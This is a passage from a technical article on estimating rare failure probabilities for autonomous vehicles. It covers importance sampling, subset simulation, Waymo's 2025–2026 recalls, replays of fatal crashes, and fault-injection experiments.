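In the glare example, the tester knew where to centre the proposal. For a real system, simulations have to supply that knowledge. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as all Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the failure distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(q^*\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

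which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The closest Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the failures.

At the start there are no failures to fit. The method gets round this by scoring each run on a graded scale, such as the smallest gap between the car and the lorry, and working towards failure in stages:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 situations from the current proposal, starting with $p(x)$ itself, and rank them by score.
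2. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst tenth have passed. If it lies beyond the real failure limit, use the real limit instead.
3. Fit a new proposal to the situations past the threshold, counting each one by its weight $p/q$.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the real limit, then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute $\hat P$.

In the glare problem, with the spread of the bell curve held at 1, the worst tenth of the first draws lie above 1.28 and average about 1.75, so the proposal's centre moves there. The worst tenth of the next draws lie above 3.04, and their weighted average, 3.32, becomes the new centre. More than a tenth of the draws then exceed 4, and the last fit moves the centre to 4.23. After these three rounds, the proposal needs about 450 draws for a 10% error, as the hand-picked one did.

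*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* describes how the search can also stall at an intermediate threshold if the only way to more dangerous outcomes is through less likely situations. The method's performance also depends on the chosen family of distributions. It performed well with a mixture of two Gaussians in the two-region test of Arief and colleagues, but a tester rarely knows how many regions to allow for. Corso and colleagues note that the failures used for fitting can in principle come from any search method, which would include adaptive stress testing, a technique for steering a simulator towards likely failures.

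### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

Another approach avoids proposals and weights altogether. It surrounds the failure set with a series of larger sets, $F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \dots \supset F_k = F$, and multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_k\mid F_{k-1}).$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs. In the glare problem, a tenth of all situations exceed the first threshold, 1.28, and a tenth of those above each threshold exceed the next, at 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. Of the situations above 3.72, 31.7% also exceed 4. The product of these fractions is $0.1^4 \times 0.317 = 0.0000317$.

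Subset simulation draws samples from $p(x)$ and keeps the worst tenth, which sets a severity threshold. It rebuilds the population by making small random changes to the samples it kept. It rejects any change that falls below the threshold and accepts the others with probabilities that keep the samples distributed according to $p(x)$ above the threshold. The worst tenth of the new population sets the next threshold. Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to events that unfold over time, by copying the runs that have come closest to failure and continuing each copy with fresh randomness.

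If the draws within each stage were independent, reducing the error to 10% in the glare problem would take about 3,800 runs per stage, or 19,000 in all. The actual number is higher because each new situation resembles the one it came from. This method needs many more than 450 runs, but the tester does not have to choose a family of distributions.

Subset simulation can also miss a region. An early threshold keeps only situations that already look dangerous, so it tends to discard hazards that give no warning, such as a sticker that stops the model detecting a sign at an otherwise quiet junction. The copies may also fail to spread from one region to another. In the two-region test, splitting gave estimates 30–40% below the true value.

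### Effective sample size and exploding weights

Draws with very unequal weights contain less information than their number suggests. The effective sample size expresses this as an equivalent number of equally weighted draws:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}_F(x_i)w(x_i)\right)^2}.$$

The 450 draws in the glare problem include about 225 failures, but their effective sample size is about 82, because a failure at 5 counts less than a fiftieth as much as one at 4. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of a proposal's quality. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compared two proposals in a simulation of water waves, and the one with roughly half as many hits had more than twice the effective sample size, 1,942 against 892.

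Effective sample size depends only on the observed weights, so it would still be about 82 if the car also failed in darkness. Theory gives a better idea of how many draws are enough, but only if the failure distribution is known. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number is roughly $e^{D(q^*\|q)}$, provided that the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much between failures. With far fewer draws, the estimate is very likely to be well below the true value, because the draws that should contribute most have not yet appeared. For plain Monte Carlo, $e^{D}$ equals $1/P_{\text{fail}}$.

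*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac et al., 2026) replaces this rule with an exact condition for a sequence of problems in which failure becomes ever rarer. The condition uses the weight of a failure, picked at random as it would occur in real use, divided by $P_{\text{fail}}$. The estimate converges if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. When the car also fails in darkness, half of all real failures have a ratio above 400 trillion.

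Weights can become very large even within a region that the proposal covers. The failures above 4 have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so a cross-entropy fit that adjusts the spread as well as the centre produces a very narrow bell curve, whose tail falls away faster than that of the real failures. A draw at 5.5 would have a weight of about 2.1, more than 60,000 times the true failure probability. Draws that far out occur about once in 550 million, so nearly every run looks precise even though the estimate's variance is infinite. Li and colleagues trace the occasional large outliers in their cross-entropy tests to this mismatch. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than such a proposal once there are enough runs for both methods to converge.

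### Many dimensions

A simulated drive has many random inputs. If they are independent, the weight of the whole drive is the product of one ratio per input. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is well designed.

Suppose the glare problem has extra inputs that don't affect the outcome, and a slightly wrong proposal shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. With 15 such inputs, the number of draws needed for a 10% error rises from 450 to about 23,000. With 100, it rises to 40 trillion, far more than plain Monte Carlo needs.

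Limiting the weight at each time step gives little protection, because the limits also multiply. A limit of 2 per step still allows a weight of 32,768 after 15 steps. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* therefore applies a smoothing parameter to the weights.

A large number of inputs is manageable when only a few directions in the input space matter and the tester can identify them. Li and colleagues obtained almost the same relative error whether the wave simulation had 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 random inputs. They used derivatives of the simulator to locate the most likely failure and the shape of the failure boundary around it. Many driving simulators do not provide these derivatives.

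### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

An assessor with one set of results needs an upper limit like $3/n$ that holds for weighted draws. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the situations from a targeted distribution $s(x)$ and the rest from $p(x)$, an arrangement known as a defensive mixture:

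$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x).$$

Since $q$ is never smaller than $(1-\alpha)\,p$, no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$,

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. In a simulated drone flight with a million draws, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain Monte Carlo. The true failure probability was about 0.0137.

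The drone fails in more than 1 in 100 flights, and the other test system, a car braking behind another, fails at a similar rate. The method is less useful for very rare failures because the last term in the formula does not shrink with the failure probability. With the drone's settings, that term is about 0.00004, which exceeds the failure probability in the glare problem. At 95% confidence, the term is at least $8.6/N$, while $N$ plain Monte Carlo runs without a failure give an upper limit of $3/N$ on the failure probability.

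A better formula could reduce that term but would not make an unsuspected failure region easier to find. Only the draws from $p(x)$ can be relied on to reach such a region, and they reach it at its natural frequency. If the tester split the draws equally between $p(x)$ and the curve centred on 4, it would take about 63,000 draws on average to hit the dark region once. To cut the number of runs by a factor of thousands and still rule out such a region, the tester has to assume something about where failures can lie.

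Arief and colleagues assume that making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe. Every situation milder than one that passed is then also safe, and treating all the others as possible failures gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. The assumption is plausible for glare, but less so for a neural network that may fail on a clean sign in slightly odd light. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the failure boundary is smooth and that nearly all the probability of failure lies close to a single most likely failure. They derive an explicit formula for the error with a finite number of draws. The error grows only as a mild polynomial in the number of dimensions, and the formula holds as long as no draw falls in a remote area where the weights become extremely large. A car that fails in both glare and darkness violates the assumption of a single most likely failure.

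### Surrogate models

When each simulation takes hours, even 450 runs may be too many. A surrogate is a fast statistical model, fitted to the runs so far, that predicts the outcome of situations nobody has simulated. Renganathan and Booth use a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. After each batch of runs, they refit the surrogate and build a proposal from the situations where it predicts that failure is likely. They then estimate the failure probability from a very large number of surrogate predictions and correct the result using the real runs in which the surrogate was wrong.

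To avoid missing a region, the method always draws some situations from $p(x)$. The share of these draws shrinks slowly enough that, with unlimited runs, they would reach every part of the input space. In a test problem with two inputs, the five starting runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. For a steel shaft with five random inputs and a failure probability of 0.0000047, it came close to the correct probability with fewer than 100 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a 10% error.

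These savings depend on the surrogate's assumption that similar inputs give similar results, which suits the bending of a shaft better than the output of a camera model. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method also scales poorly with the number of inputs. Their proof of convergence applies to an unlimited number of runs, so it does not show that 100 runs are enough for a new system.

### Knowing the operational distribution

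Every weight contains $p(x)$, so an unbiased estimate is right on average only for the $p(x)$ that the tester supplied. If brightness varies 10% more than the tester assumed, the true probability of $x$ exceeding 4 is 0.000138, more than four times the calculated value. The standard error and effective sample size would not reveal the mistake, and more simulation would only make the wrong answer more precise. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, the assurance company that employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, therefore makes the guarantee conditional on an appropriate operating distribution and a sufficiently realistic simulator.

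The tail is the part of $p(x)$ for which records are scarcest. A brightness above 4 occurs once in about 32,000 approaches, so a fleet's few thousand recordings probably contain none, and the tester has to extrapolate from a fitted curve. The frequency of a combination of common conditions is easier to estimate. If snow covers one sign in 100 and a lorry crosses on one approach in 100, then 10,000 recordings contain about 100 examples of each. Multiplying the two frequencies gives one in 10,000 for both together, provided snow and lorries are independent. If lorries are twice as likely to be crossing in snow, perhaps because they cannot stop in time, the true frequency is double, but the recordings would contain only about two such approaches as evidence of the dependence.

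When better data on $p(x)$ become available, the tester can reuse the existing simulations as long as the original proposal covered the situations that have become more common. The outcome of each run stays the same, so the tester can recalculate the weights for a snowier city or a wider spread of brightness and see how much $\hat P$ changes. Reweighting cannot account for a condition that the simulator never varied.

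## Past incidents as evidence and as test cases

To sample from the tail, a tester needs some idea of where failures lie. Incident reports are a natural place to look because each describes a real failure, in conditions that engineers can try to reconstruct. They also contain clues about what earlier tests missed. The recalls that the robotaxi company Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026 are useful for both purposes.

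### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and reached such a bus. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before.

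The Austin school district documented 19 more cases. In one, according to The Robot Report's account of the district's letter, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

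Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the path.

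Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. The company installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

Those figures give a rough idea of how hard the fault would have been to find by ordinary driving. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered about 14 million miles between the first citation and the last, or 1.2 million miles per citation. A million miles of normal test driving with the new release would therefore have had about a 43% chance of producing no citation. Violations were more frequent than citations, because some went uncited, but cars tested during the summer holidays would have encountered hardly any school buses. A few hundred simulated encounters with stopped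 buses would probably have exposed the fault much sooner, if the simulated bus triggered the same wrong prediction.

State laws cover stopped school buses, and Waymo had written software specifically for them, so a stopped bus was a known scenario in the terms of ISO 21448. The interaction between this old feature and an updated prediction method was new. The combination of a stopped bus and a prediction that the car was blocking it probably belonged to Area 3 of the standard until September. An analyst who checked the test set for "school bus, lights flashing" could have ticked that condition and still missed the fault. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so it is unclear whether they left out stopped buses or included them in too few variations.

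### Incidents after the repair

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026 according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began a formal review of whether the repair was adequate. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that NHTSA opened the review because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and it has not yet reached a finding.

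Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). It had received 12 in seven weeks of 2025, so the gap is some evidence of improvement. But the gap includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it. Waymo found the first known case of the fault through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it.

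NHTSA's statement that most incidents occurred after the repair is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the review opened nearly 51 weeks after that. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period, most would fall after the repair even if it had cut the weekly number by four-fifths. School holidays and the growth of the fleet further complicate the comparison. Measuring the improvement would require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. The later incidents do show that Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the repair.

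One of those incidents had a quite different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the opposite side of the road. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

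The November correction stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over the duty to wait. It could not have prevented the January incident, in which the software relied on a person's wrong answer. The hazard, a car passing a stopped school bus, had at least two causes, and the correction addressed only one. Testing the camera model alone would also have missed the January failure, because the fault lay in how the whole system handled uncertainty.

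### Closed lanes, floodwater and hand signals

Waymo's 2026 recalls raise the same question of whether the developer had met an unknown situation or had tested a known one too little. In April, one of its cars drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that, on faster roads, might cause a car to slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable. The software could detect the water, so the developers had evidently considered flooding. The weakness was in the response, and a test that scored only detection would have counted such a case as a success.

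Roadworks were a more persistent problem. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had driven past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it had not recognised the construction zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and all the affected cars had new software by 29 June.

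Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways because Waymo vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, though it had no software fix at the time. None of these closed-lane incidents caused a collision.

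A planned, signposted lane closure is ordinary on a freeway, so the Phoenix cases look like inadequate testing of a known situation. The May incidents possibly involved something less obvious, a conflict between two hazards that the software could handle separately. By October, Waymo had known about closed lanes for at least six months and had already repaired its software once. The new tests may have covered too few kinds of closure or failed to reproduce the features that caused the errors, or the autumn incidents may have had different causes, as with the school buses.

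An incident with a police roadblock is a better candidate for an unknown situation. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from an obstruction ahead. A Waymo car in California tried to overtake a patrol car that was doing this. No sign or lane marking tells drivers what to do. The manoeuvre had also confused Hogan, who had moved to the state a few years earlier, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police car. California's highway patrol knows the procedure well, so developers could have learned of it by asking.

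Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Hand signals and blocked views are both known conditions, but a list of separate conditions tends to leave out combinations such as losing sight of the officer halfway through an instruction. Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

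In most of these cases, the general situation was known, and the failure depended on a detail or a combination that targeted tests could have looked for.

### From an incident to a test

Engineers first reconstruct the incident from the car's logs, video and any police report, establishing where each vehicle and person was, how fast each was moving and what the signals showed. They put this information into a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what it perceives next. Stored recordings are enough only for testing the camera model by itself.

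The next task is to find the fault or trigger. For the September school-bus incidents, engineers could replace the prediction that the car was blocking the bus with a correct one and rerun the simulation. If the car then stayed where it was, they would have good evidence that the prediction caused the failure. For the January incident, they would change the remote assistant's answer. Without this step, a test may reproduce the scene but not the failure. A simulated bus with flashing lights would not test the January fault if the simulated assistant always gave the right answer. The test has to introduce the wrong answer, which is a simple form of fault injection.

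The test also needs a condition for passing. The car must stay still until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arm. Requiring only that the car avoid a collision would be too weak, because every school-bus violation covered by the recall would have met that condition.

An incident is only one point in a large family of situations. Suppose the engineers describe an encounter with a bus by six quantities:

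- the car's speed;
- its angle of approach;
- its distance from the bus when the stop arm comes out;
- the number of other cars that pass;
- the position of the nearest child;
- the delay before a remote assistant answers.

If each of the six quantities takes only five values, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ versions of the incident, including the recorded one. Software that passes the recorded version could still fail in many others. Engineers therefore vary the quantities, either over a grid or with a search method that moves towards more dangerous versions. The variations should include small changes, to find the range of conditions in which the original failure occurs, and structural ones, such as adding a second bus or an officer waving the car through.

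Hogan seems too pessimistic in thinking that developers will have to encounter the social complications of driving and solve them as they come. In the same article, Hogan suggests that someone who is not a police officer might wave a car through a red light, or that a police diversion might lead a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. Engineers can write both as variants of the hand-signal incident without waiting for either to happen, but they still need an incident or an idea to start from.

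Finally, the engineers keep the whole family of tests and rerun it after every change to the software, including changes that seem unrelated. The August 2025 release shows why, since it updated the prediction of other road users' behaviour and not the rules for school buses. One run of each version is often too few. If a fault appears in one encounter in 20, a single run passes 95% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

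### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Developers can also test their software on crashes that involved human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, simulated how the company's software would have performed in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Chandler was part of the area where Waymo ran its driverless taxi service.

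The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. Usable records existed for 92, but the road had changed too much in one of those. The remaining 91 crashes had 166 participants involved in the first impact. The researchers excluded 56 whom a Waymo car could not sensibly replace, such as motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of heavy vehicles, and another 19 because the location had no suitable map or the speed limit was above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, one at a time.

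Each driver was either an initiator, who made the first surprising move (for instance, turning left across oncoming traffic), or a responder, who had to react to it. These roles do not imply legal blame. The final set had 52 initiators and 39 responders.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for or who would use them. If the original driver had been speeding, a simulated car that started from the same place but kept to the speed limit would arrive later and might miss the other vehicle even if the software did nothing to avoid it. In most cases, Waymo's researchers therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They placed the simulated car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and then let the software drive. The other vehicle followed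 its path without braking or swerving, which generally made the test harder.

The software, a February 2021 version, sometimes behaved differently from run to run, so the researchers ran every case five times and reported the worst outcome. Where they did not know exactly when a traffic light had changed to amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and again kept the worst outcome.

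| Type of crash | Initiator: avoided | Responder: avoided | Responder: less severe | Responder: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **52 of 52** | **32 of 39** | **4** | **3** |

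As the initiator, the simulated car avoided every crash and never needed to brake or steer urgently. As the responder, it avoided 82% of crashes and made another 10% less severe. In those four less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the car's path at the last moment, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell by a factor of 1.3 to 15. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, much as it had hit the original driver.

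The perfect score for initiators shows only that the software did not repeat particular human errors in a simulator. The original drivers had run red lights, misjudged gaps in traffic or drifted out of their lanes. Software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane avoids many of these crashes by driving normally. The test could not show whether the software would make errors of its own, because the researchers had chosen only situations in which a person had failed.

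The responder results are a better test because someone else created the danger, and a machine would face it as much as a person would. But there are only 39 cases, and most of the detail in each came from a single reconstruction. Five runs would have only a 23% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in 20. Scanlon and colleagues did not vary the reconstructed speeds and positions to see how close each success had been to a crash. They acknowledge this limit and say the results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety. They also warn that judging the system by such a small set could lead developers to fit the software to those crashes. For that reason, Waymo considers every collision it observes, on the road or in outside crash records, for a larger collection of thousands of test scenarios.

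Waymo also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it controlled the simulator and the rules for including cases. It used every eligible fatal crash and had an outside firm do the reconstructions, which left less room to pick favourable cases. Neither precaution makes the simulator realistic. It modelled the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but such a simulation may still lack the odd visual details that cause a camera model to fail. An outside group could check this only with access to the software and the simulator.

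### An attentive driver in the same conflicts

According to the police, many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were drunk or otherwise impaired, so avoiding their crashes was a low standard. In a 2022 follow-up, Waymo compared its software with a more demanding standard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, built a model of a driver more consistent than any real person, one who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the developing danger. The model's response time depends on how the situation unfolds, and the researchers combined it with a model of how people brake and steer in an emergency.

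The comparison used the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's software had needed to take urgent action, excluding those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and the model reduced it by 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software (7% of the original) as with the model (16%).

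The difference in prevented collisions comes from two cases. If those were the only two in which one driver crashed and the other did not, the software would do better in both by chance a quarter of the time. The injury figures are more persuasive, because Waymo's model of human reactions did not do better than the software in any of the 16 cases. But they depend on that model and on the same reconstructions and simulator as the original study.

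The comparison is also limited to the emergency response, because the modelled careful driver started with the Waymo car's speed and position from before the conflict. A careful person might have approached some of these junctions more slowly, or might have approached faster and had less time to react. The researchers chose this restriction to separate skill in an emergency from the habits that prevent one. It leaves out the judgement that failed in the school-bus cases, where the car created danger by moving when it should have waited.

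Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested software from before Waymo's large-scale service. By July 2025, the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles. Waymo now uses results from real roads to support its claim, which Rivers reports, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recall filings of 2025 and 2026 also provide a public record of errors that the software itself made, which neither replay could supply.

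Hardly any of those errors could have appeared in the Chandler set, so the software could have scored 100% in both roles and still had every fault that later led to a recall. The 45 mph limit excluded freeways, including the closed freeway lanes. Every crash with a recorded road surface had happened on a dry road, which rules out floods. The set came from a database of fatal crashes, which would not include a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

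### Selection bias in incident records

A collection of incidents contains only situations in which something went wrong and someone recorded it. Let $s$ be a kind of situation and $F$ a failure. The collection shows how failures divide among situations, $P(s \mid F)$, but a tester who wants to know where the software is weak needs the chance of failure in each situation, $P(F \mid s)$. The two are related by

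$$P(F \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(s)}.$$

Suppose a fleet recorded 12 failures in 100,000 encounters with stopped buses and eight in 1,000 encounters with roadworks. The failure rates are 0.012% and 0.8%, so the software is about 67 times as likely to fail at roadworks, even though they account for fewer incidents. An analyst could not work this out from the incidents alone, because calculating the rates also requires the number of encounters that went well.

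The chance that an incident is recorded also varies. The Austin bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, and Austin's schools documented 19 violations in all, compared with six in Atlanta. Waymo's cars may have driven worse in Austin, they may have met more buses there, or more of the buses there may have had cameras. A failure that looks like normal driving is less likely to be recorded. If a car's software fails to recognise the warning lights on a stationary bus and the car passes it while nobody is filming, the car's own log may show an uneventful trip.

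The bias is greater with crashes caused by people, because they rarely involve situations that people handle easily and software does not. A rolling roadblock is a plausible example, since most people simply slow down behind the police car. A developer might reasonably use human crashes as the proposal distribution in importance sampling, because they contain more dangerous situations than ordinary traffic. Drunk drivers and missed red lights would then appear often, but situations that are hard only for software would hardly appear, so the estimate would be too low, as it was for the car that also failed in darkness.

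Incidents involving driverless cars fill part of this gap, especially if developers share them, because a trigger that caused an error in one company's software may also cause one in another's. But they only include faults that have already appeared on the road. Once engineers have repaired a fault, the tests they built from it should pass, so the pass rate on old incidents approaches 100% even if the software has new faults. A high pass rate is still good evidence that old failures have not returned. To check whether a repair works more broadly, developers can hide some variants of each incident from the team making the repair and run them only after the team has finished.

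## Experiments that inject faults into components

Engineers can use fault injection to test a fault before it has caused any incident. They start with a fault model, which describes what goes wrong, by how much and for how long, such as "the perception software reports no pedestrian for one second". They then choose a place for the fault, such as one output of one software module, and a moment in a simulated drive. They run the drive without the fault as a reference, called the golden run, and repeat it with only the fault added. They compare the two runs on a safety measure, such as the smallest distance to another road user. If the simulator or the software behaves differently from run to run, they need many runs of each kind to separate the effect of the fault from ordinary variation.

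Many faults do not change the car's behaviour because a later step corrects or ignores the wrong value. Engineers call these faults masked. Others crash the software, but a crash is easy to notice, so a backup computer can take over. Wrong values that look plausible are more dangerous because they can reach the brakes or steering without raising an alarm.

### Bits, sensors and perceptions

At the lowest level, engineers flip single bits in a processor or memory, as radiation or a low supply voltage sometimes does. The effect depends on which bit changes. A neural network often stores each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit makes it about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

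Engineers can also corrupt the sensor data, for example by blacking out pixels, freezing a frame or rotating the camera image as if someone had knocked the camera. This tests the perception model and everything that depends on it, but the results apply mainly to that sensor and that model. Some testers train an algorithm to search in simulation for the most damaging sensor noise.

A third option is to edit the list of objects that the planner receives, leaving the sensors and the perception model unchanged. The tester deletes a pedestrian from the list or adds a car that does not exist. A dirty lens, a flipped bit or poor training could each produce the same false list, so one experiment covers many causes. But the experiment cannot show how often any of them would produce the error, or whether the perception software would have masked the original fault.

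### One second of blindness

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2\times5) = 40$ metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead and the perception software reports nothing for one second, the car covers 20 metres before it starts to brake and needs 60 metres in total. It hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which can be fatal. If the pedestrian were 70 metres away, the same fault would be harmless because the car would stop 10 metres short.

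At 35 metres, the car would have hit the pedestrian even without the fault. One second of blindness therefore turns a safe stop into a collision only when the gap is between 40 and 60 metres. If the blindness had ended before the pedestrian stepped out, it would not have affected the outcome, since the car had no reason to brake until then.

Shorter faults cause collisions over a much narrower range of gaps. In software that updates 7.5 times a second, losing one frame makes the car travel 2.7 metres further before it brakes, so a collision requires a gap between 40 and 42.7 metres. If gaps were spread evenly between 40 and 240 metres, only 1.3% of one-frame faults would cause a collision, even if they all occurred just as the car should have started braking. Testers who choose faults and moments at random will rarely hit such a combination.

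### Bayesian fault injection

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) looked for dangerous combinations in two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Both versions are long out of date, but the experiment shows why random injection finds so little.

The researchers first tried random faults. In 2,400 simulated drives with NVIDIA's software, they flipped bits in the results of calculations on the graphics processor. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed the final driving commands, and another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. None caused a hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or straying out of the lane. In all, they report injecting about 5,000 random faults over several weeks without causing a hazard.

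Jha and colleagues attribute this to masking. The software recalculated its commands several times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. It also combined data from several sensors and smoothed its commands. Longer faults were harder to mask. Holding the throttle at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames led to a hazard when the car had too little time left to stop.

The researchers would have needed 98,400 simulation runs to find every dangerous single fault, testing each of 41 fault types in each of the 2,400 frames of a drive. They give the time for this as 272 days in one place and 615 days in others. Their stated nine minutes per run gives 615 days, while 272 days would require about four minutes per run.

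Instead, they used a statistical model to predict the effect of each fault and simulated only the faults that it marked as dangerous. They measured safety by the margin

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is its stopping distance. In the example above, the margin with a 50-metre gap is 10 metres before the fault and −10 metres after it. The dangerous faults are those that turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one:

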